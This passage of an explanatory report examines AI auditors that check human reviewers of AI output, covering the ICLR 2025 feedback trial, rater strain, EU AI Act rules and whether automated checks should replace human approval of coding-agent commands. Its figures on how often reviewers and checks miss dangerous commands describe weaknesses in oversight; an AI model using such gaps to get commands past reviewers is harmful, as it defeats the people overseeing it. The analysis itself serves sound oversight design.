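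| Private feedback | Annoyance, or a sound review made worse | A specific reason the reviewer can check and ignore |
| Retraining | Hours of work and some embarrassment | Several confirmed errors of the same kind |
| Changed workload | Lost income, or a strict reviewer moved off the job | A comparison with colleagues doing the same work |
| Exclusion of labels | Lost data and perhaps a lost minority view | A confirmed error, or a random sample of the person's work |
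| Loss of pay or work | A livelihood | Blind expert review of a random sample, and a chance to reply |

Suppose that acting on a correct flag does an amount of good B, and acting on a false one does an amount of harm C. If p is the chance that the flag is right, acting is worthwhile on average when pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(B + C). If unneeded feedback does a tenth as much harm as useful feedback does good, sending feedback is worthwhile when p is above about 9%. If dismissing a sound reviewer does nine times as much harm as dismissing a careless one does good, p must be above 90% to justify dismissal. For a dismissal, p is the chance that the person is careless, not the chance that one of their reviews was bad.

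Some responses also make the auditor's mistakes easier to discover. A second review of the item exposes a false flag, but when a company deletes the label, usually nobody looks at the item again, so a false flag may never be noticed.

The response also has to fit the cause. Retraining may help a reviewer who didn't know how a Python library works. It will do little for one who knows the library well but approves code without reading it, and nothing for one who acts in bad faith.

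### Private feedback at a scientific conference

The best evidence on feedback comes from reviewers of scientific papers, not AI output. In autumn 2024, the machine learning conference ICLR ran a randomised trial of AI feedback on reviews (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*). The trial randomly assigned each paper to have none, half or all of its reviews selected for feedback.

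An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet read it alongside the paper. Each listed vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Further calls to the model merged the two lists and removed nitpicks. Automated tests then checked, for instance, that the feedback did more than restate the reviewer's comment. Processing each review took about a minute and cost around 50 cents.

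Reviewers could ignore the feedback, which only they and the conference's programme chairs could see. The organisers had promised in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* (2024) that it would not be used in decisions on papers.

The trial covered 44,831 reviews. The organisers selected 22,467 of them and posted feedback on 18,946, fewer than the "more than 20,000" in the paper's summary. The system classified most of the other selected reviews as needing no feedback, and 829 got none because the suggestions failed the tests.

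Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Roughly a third of the revisions would therefore probably have happened anyway. Revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words, but reviewers who revise may differ from those who don't. Those who submitted early, for example, were more likely to revise. It is fairer to compare everyone selected for feedback with everyone in the control group. Reviews grew by an average of 21 words in the first group and 7 in the second, so selection for feedback added about 14 words to the average review.

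#### Were the longer reviews better?

Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues drew those 100 from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them, so the result doesn't describe revisions in general. The judges also saw no revisions from the control group, and they might have preferred those just as often. Length may have swayed them too, since Thakkar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who rated peer reviews were highly susceptible to bias from length.

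Two examples show that a better review need not be much longer. One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system replied that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Another reviewer complained that a paper's experiments covered too few visual tasks. The system suggested two questions for the paper's authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review. This made the review easier to act on, but the added thought came from the model.

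Nobody checked what share of the suggestions were right. By Claude's own count, reviewers adopted 12,222 of 69,836 (17.5%). They may have rejected the rest because the suggestions were wrong, or they may never have read them.

The feedback hardly affected reviewers' verdicts. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers who received feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and average score changes did not differ significantly. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers selected for feedback, and those reviewers wrote 5.5% longer answers. Thakkar and colleagues take this as a sign of engagement. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none. This difference could easily be due to chance, though the trial was too small to rule out an increase of about three percentage points.

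The trial is good evidence that private, optional feedback can get some people to write more specific reviews, but weak evidence that feedback corrects mistakes, because the system rarely pointed out misunderstandings. It could do so only when it was certain and could quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong. A company could test feedback on reviewers of AI output by giving it to a random half of them, then planting errors in the output they all review later and comparing how many each group catches.

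### When should the task change instead?

Feedback and retraining do little for a reviewer whose job makes good reviewing impossible. When 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, changing the prompts made more sense than retraining 910 people. Automation bias also depends partly on how the work is organised, according to *Automation bias in the AI Act*.

Suppose reviewers get 2% of reviews wrong on the day shift and 8% on the night shift, because everyone is more tired at night. An AI auditor that catches 90% of wrong reviews and mistakenly flags 5% of correct ones will flag 6.7% of the day shift's reviews and 11.8% of the night shift's. A manager who ranks people by flags will conclude that the night reviewers are nearly twice as bad. If two reviewers swap shifts and their flag rates swap too, the shift is causing the difference.

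The same comparison works for other causes. An employer can check whether flags increase with the number of items in a session, with a shorter time limit or after a change to the screen. If an approval window cuts off long commands, for example, reviewers will miss dangers at the end of a command however hard they concentrate. The employer should respond to a flag by changing the task when most reviewers do worse under the same conditions, or when one reviewer does well again once conditions improve.

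#### Strain that affects everyone at once

Comparing colleagues will not reveal a problem that affects them all. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the researchers suggest that prolonged stress or distressing material could change which chatbot answers raters prefer. They start from the usual model of such choices, in which each answer has a score, and let the score depend on the rater's state s:

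P(rater prefers answer A to answer B) = σ(score of A in state s − score of B in state s),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a difference in scores into a probability.

For instance, a rested rater might score a blunt reply and a soothing one equally and choose each half the time. If strain raises the soothing reply's score by 0.85, a strained rater will choose it 70% of the time. When 60% of the labels come from strained raters, the raters as a group will choose the soothing reply in 62% of comparisons. If a company collects a million more labels under the same conditions, it will measure the 62% more precisely, but the bias will remain.

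Checking how often raters agree could make matters worse. Two rested raters would agree on this pair half the time, while two strained raters would agree 58% of the time, so strain would look like an improvement in quality.

This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a plan for a pilot study, not results. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate content or label harmful material, not from people who compare chatbot answers. But the same workers may rotate between these jobs and carry the strain with them. Public preference data rarely includes workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier, so outsiders can't use it to test the hypothesis. An employer could record all of this, give randomly chosen raters shorter sessions or a break from distressing material, and see whether their preferences change.

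### How do people respond to automated monitoring?

*AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025) cites an OECD survey in which over 70% of managers said their firms used at least one automated tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees. It also cites a European Commission survey in which workers overwhelmingly supported rules on AI in the workplace.

How reviewers respond to an AI auditor that affects their pay is largely untested. The ICLR trial didn't test this, because its feedback carried no penalty and only the reviewer and the programme chairs saw it. Three-quarters of the reviewers who received it made no substantial changes. A penalty would probably get more of them to make changes, but some would do so only to satisfy the auditor.

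In Liu, Cai and colleagues' model of golden questions, labellers who face tests do just enough work to pass. Reviewers might also game an audit in other ways. If the auditor flags fast reviews, a reviewer can leave an item open without working on it, and if it flags disagreement, the safest course is to guess its answer. An employer could detect some of this by checking whether reviewers' audit scores rise while their catch rate on hidden errors stays flat.

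Monitoring might also add to the stress that makes people review badly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list monitoring as one of the conditions that workers in different labelling jobs may share. If an AI auditor makes a whole team anxious, their labels could shift together, and comparing team members with each other would show nothing unusual.

Appeals let people correct the auditor, but a low number of successful appeals doesn't show that it is accurate. Take the auditor from earlier that raises 670 flags, of which 490 are false. Suppose reviewers contest a fifth of the false flags and win every time. The company will overturn 98 flags, or 15% of the total, and may conclude that the other 85% were right, when only 27% were. Contractors who fear losing work may contest even fewer. A company should therefore recheck a random sample of the flags that nobody contests.

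### What does European law require?

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Its human-oversight rule (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

An AI system that audits employees may itself be high-risk under the EU AI Act. *Annex III*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of persons" in work-related relationships. A company could then have one group of people overseeing an AI system, an AI auditor checking their work, and a second group overseeing the auditor. The second group is useful only if its members can judge the auditor's flags for themselves. The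 employer could test whether they simply confirm every flag by including some it knows to be false.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, including ones that detect patterns in past decisions and aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance or reliability. An auditor that scores each reviewer for carelessness would almost certainly be profiling them.

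The Commission's worked examples, on its *Employment* page, suggest where the line falls:

- A tutoring platform scores its self-employed teachers and automatically suspends those with low scores. The system is high-risk, which suggests that freelance data labellers would have the same protection.
- An employer uses AI to look for bias in past hiring decisions, with all personal details anonymised. The system is exempt.
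- An employer's system gives staff feedback on their progress in voluntary training, and gives it to nobody else. The system is not on the high-risk list. An auditor that gave private feedback on real work would be a less certain case, because it would be evaluating job performance.

Putting a manager between the AI auditor and the decision does not stop the system from being classified as high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The Commission published that guidance as a draft in May 2026, so details could change.

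#### When do the rules apply?

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, including those used in employment. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments took effect in July. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

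Systems on the market before the new date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that puts an AI auditor into service in November 2027 could therefore avoid these duties for years. Replacing the auditor's underlying model might count as a significant change, but regulators and courts would have to decide that.

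Once the rules apply, people subject to high-risk systems will also have a right to a meaningful explanation from the organisation that uses the system, as Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. For a reviewer, a useful explanation would list the faults the auditor found and the reviews in which it found them.

#### Data protection and platform work

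The AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in place, and Article 22 of the GDPR limits what an employer can do with a flag. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Where the law allows such decisions, the person can generally ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Automatically closing a labeller's account would probably fall under Article 22, but sending one item for a second review probably would not.

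The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through digital platforms, which may include some data labellers. According to Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk*, the directive ensures that humans make or review decisions that greatly affect working conditions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. But in August, Szabová (2026) reported in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* that progress had been slow, and that the Czech Republic expected the main provisions to take effect in January 2027. For some time, a labeller's protection may therefore depend on which country they work in.

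Yusifli, a doctoral researcher, argues that the AI Act's product-safety approach doesn't adequately address the unequal power between employers and workers. An auditor could meet every technical requirement and still leave a reviewer afraid to contest a flag. The Act does allow member states to adopt rules more favourable to workers (see the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

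### Should companies replace reviewers instead of auditing them?

If people review badly and an automated check does better, a company could drop the routine human review. It would then have no reviewers to monitor, and those people could do more useful work. Audits and retraining would also have to counteract people's tendency to miss the failures of a system they trust. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on an earlier draft of the Act, predicts that this tendency will make supervision harder as AI improves.

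The case for replacing human reviewers with an automated check depends on how many errors people catch that the check misses. Suppose a coding agent proposes a million commands, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and the check blocks 890 of those. People then review each remaining command for five seconds, which takes about 1,400 hours. Anthropic's testers rejected about 14% of dangerous commands overall, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that the automated check had allowed. If people reject the 110 remaining dangerous commands at that lower rate, they will stop five or six, or about one for every 250 hours of review.

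People may stop far more dangerous commands per hour if they review fewer commands. Suppose the check sends them only the 10,000 commands on which its confidence was lowest, and these include half of the 110 dangerous ones. At a minute each, the review takes about 170 hours. If the extra time lets people reject a third of the dangerous commands they see, they will stop about 18, or one for every nine hours of review. They would still miss every dangerous command that the check allowed with high confidence, so the company should also have them review a random sample of the rest.

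The case for keeping people is stronger in other kinds of work. In a study by Shi, Christ and colleagues, human committees corrected over a third of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors when they worked without its help, and a company that replaced them would lose those corrections. An automated check, however accurate, also can't take over from people whose role is to represent a community or help decide how a chatbot should behave.

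Dropping human review could also leave fewer people able to check the AI. *Automation bias in the AI Act* quotes a European Parliament opinion warning that people who rely too much on AI miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. A hospital that stopped having doctors review AI drafts might save time for years, then find that few of its younger doctors could tell whether the automated check was working.

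*Fighting Fire with Fire* proposes a compromise for academic journals, in which a language model reviews each paper first, authors can contest its assessments, and people oversee the process. Those people resolve disputes instead of reading everything. This works better for papers than for AI-drafted medical replies, because an author has the knowledge and motive to challenge a bad review, while a patient may not realise that the advice was wrong.

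The law also places some limits on replacing human reviewers. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, with measures suited to its risks and autonomy, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. Remote biometric identification is an exception. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless this is disproportionate under EU or national law in areas such as policing and border control. Most other employers could replace item-by-item approval with automated checks and a smaller group of human overseers, provided those people had the time, skill and authority to intervene.
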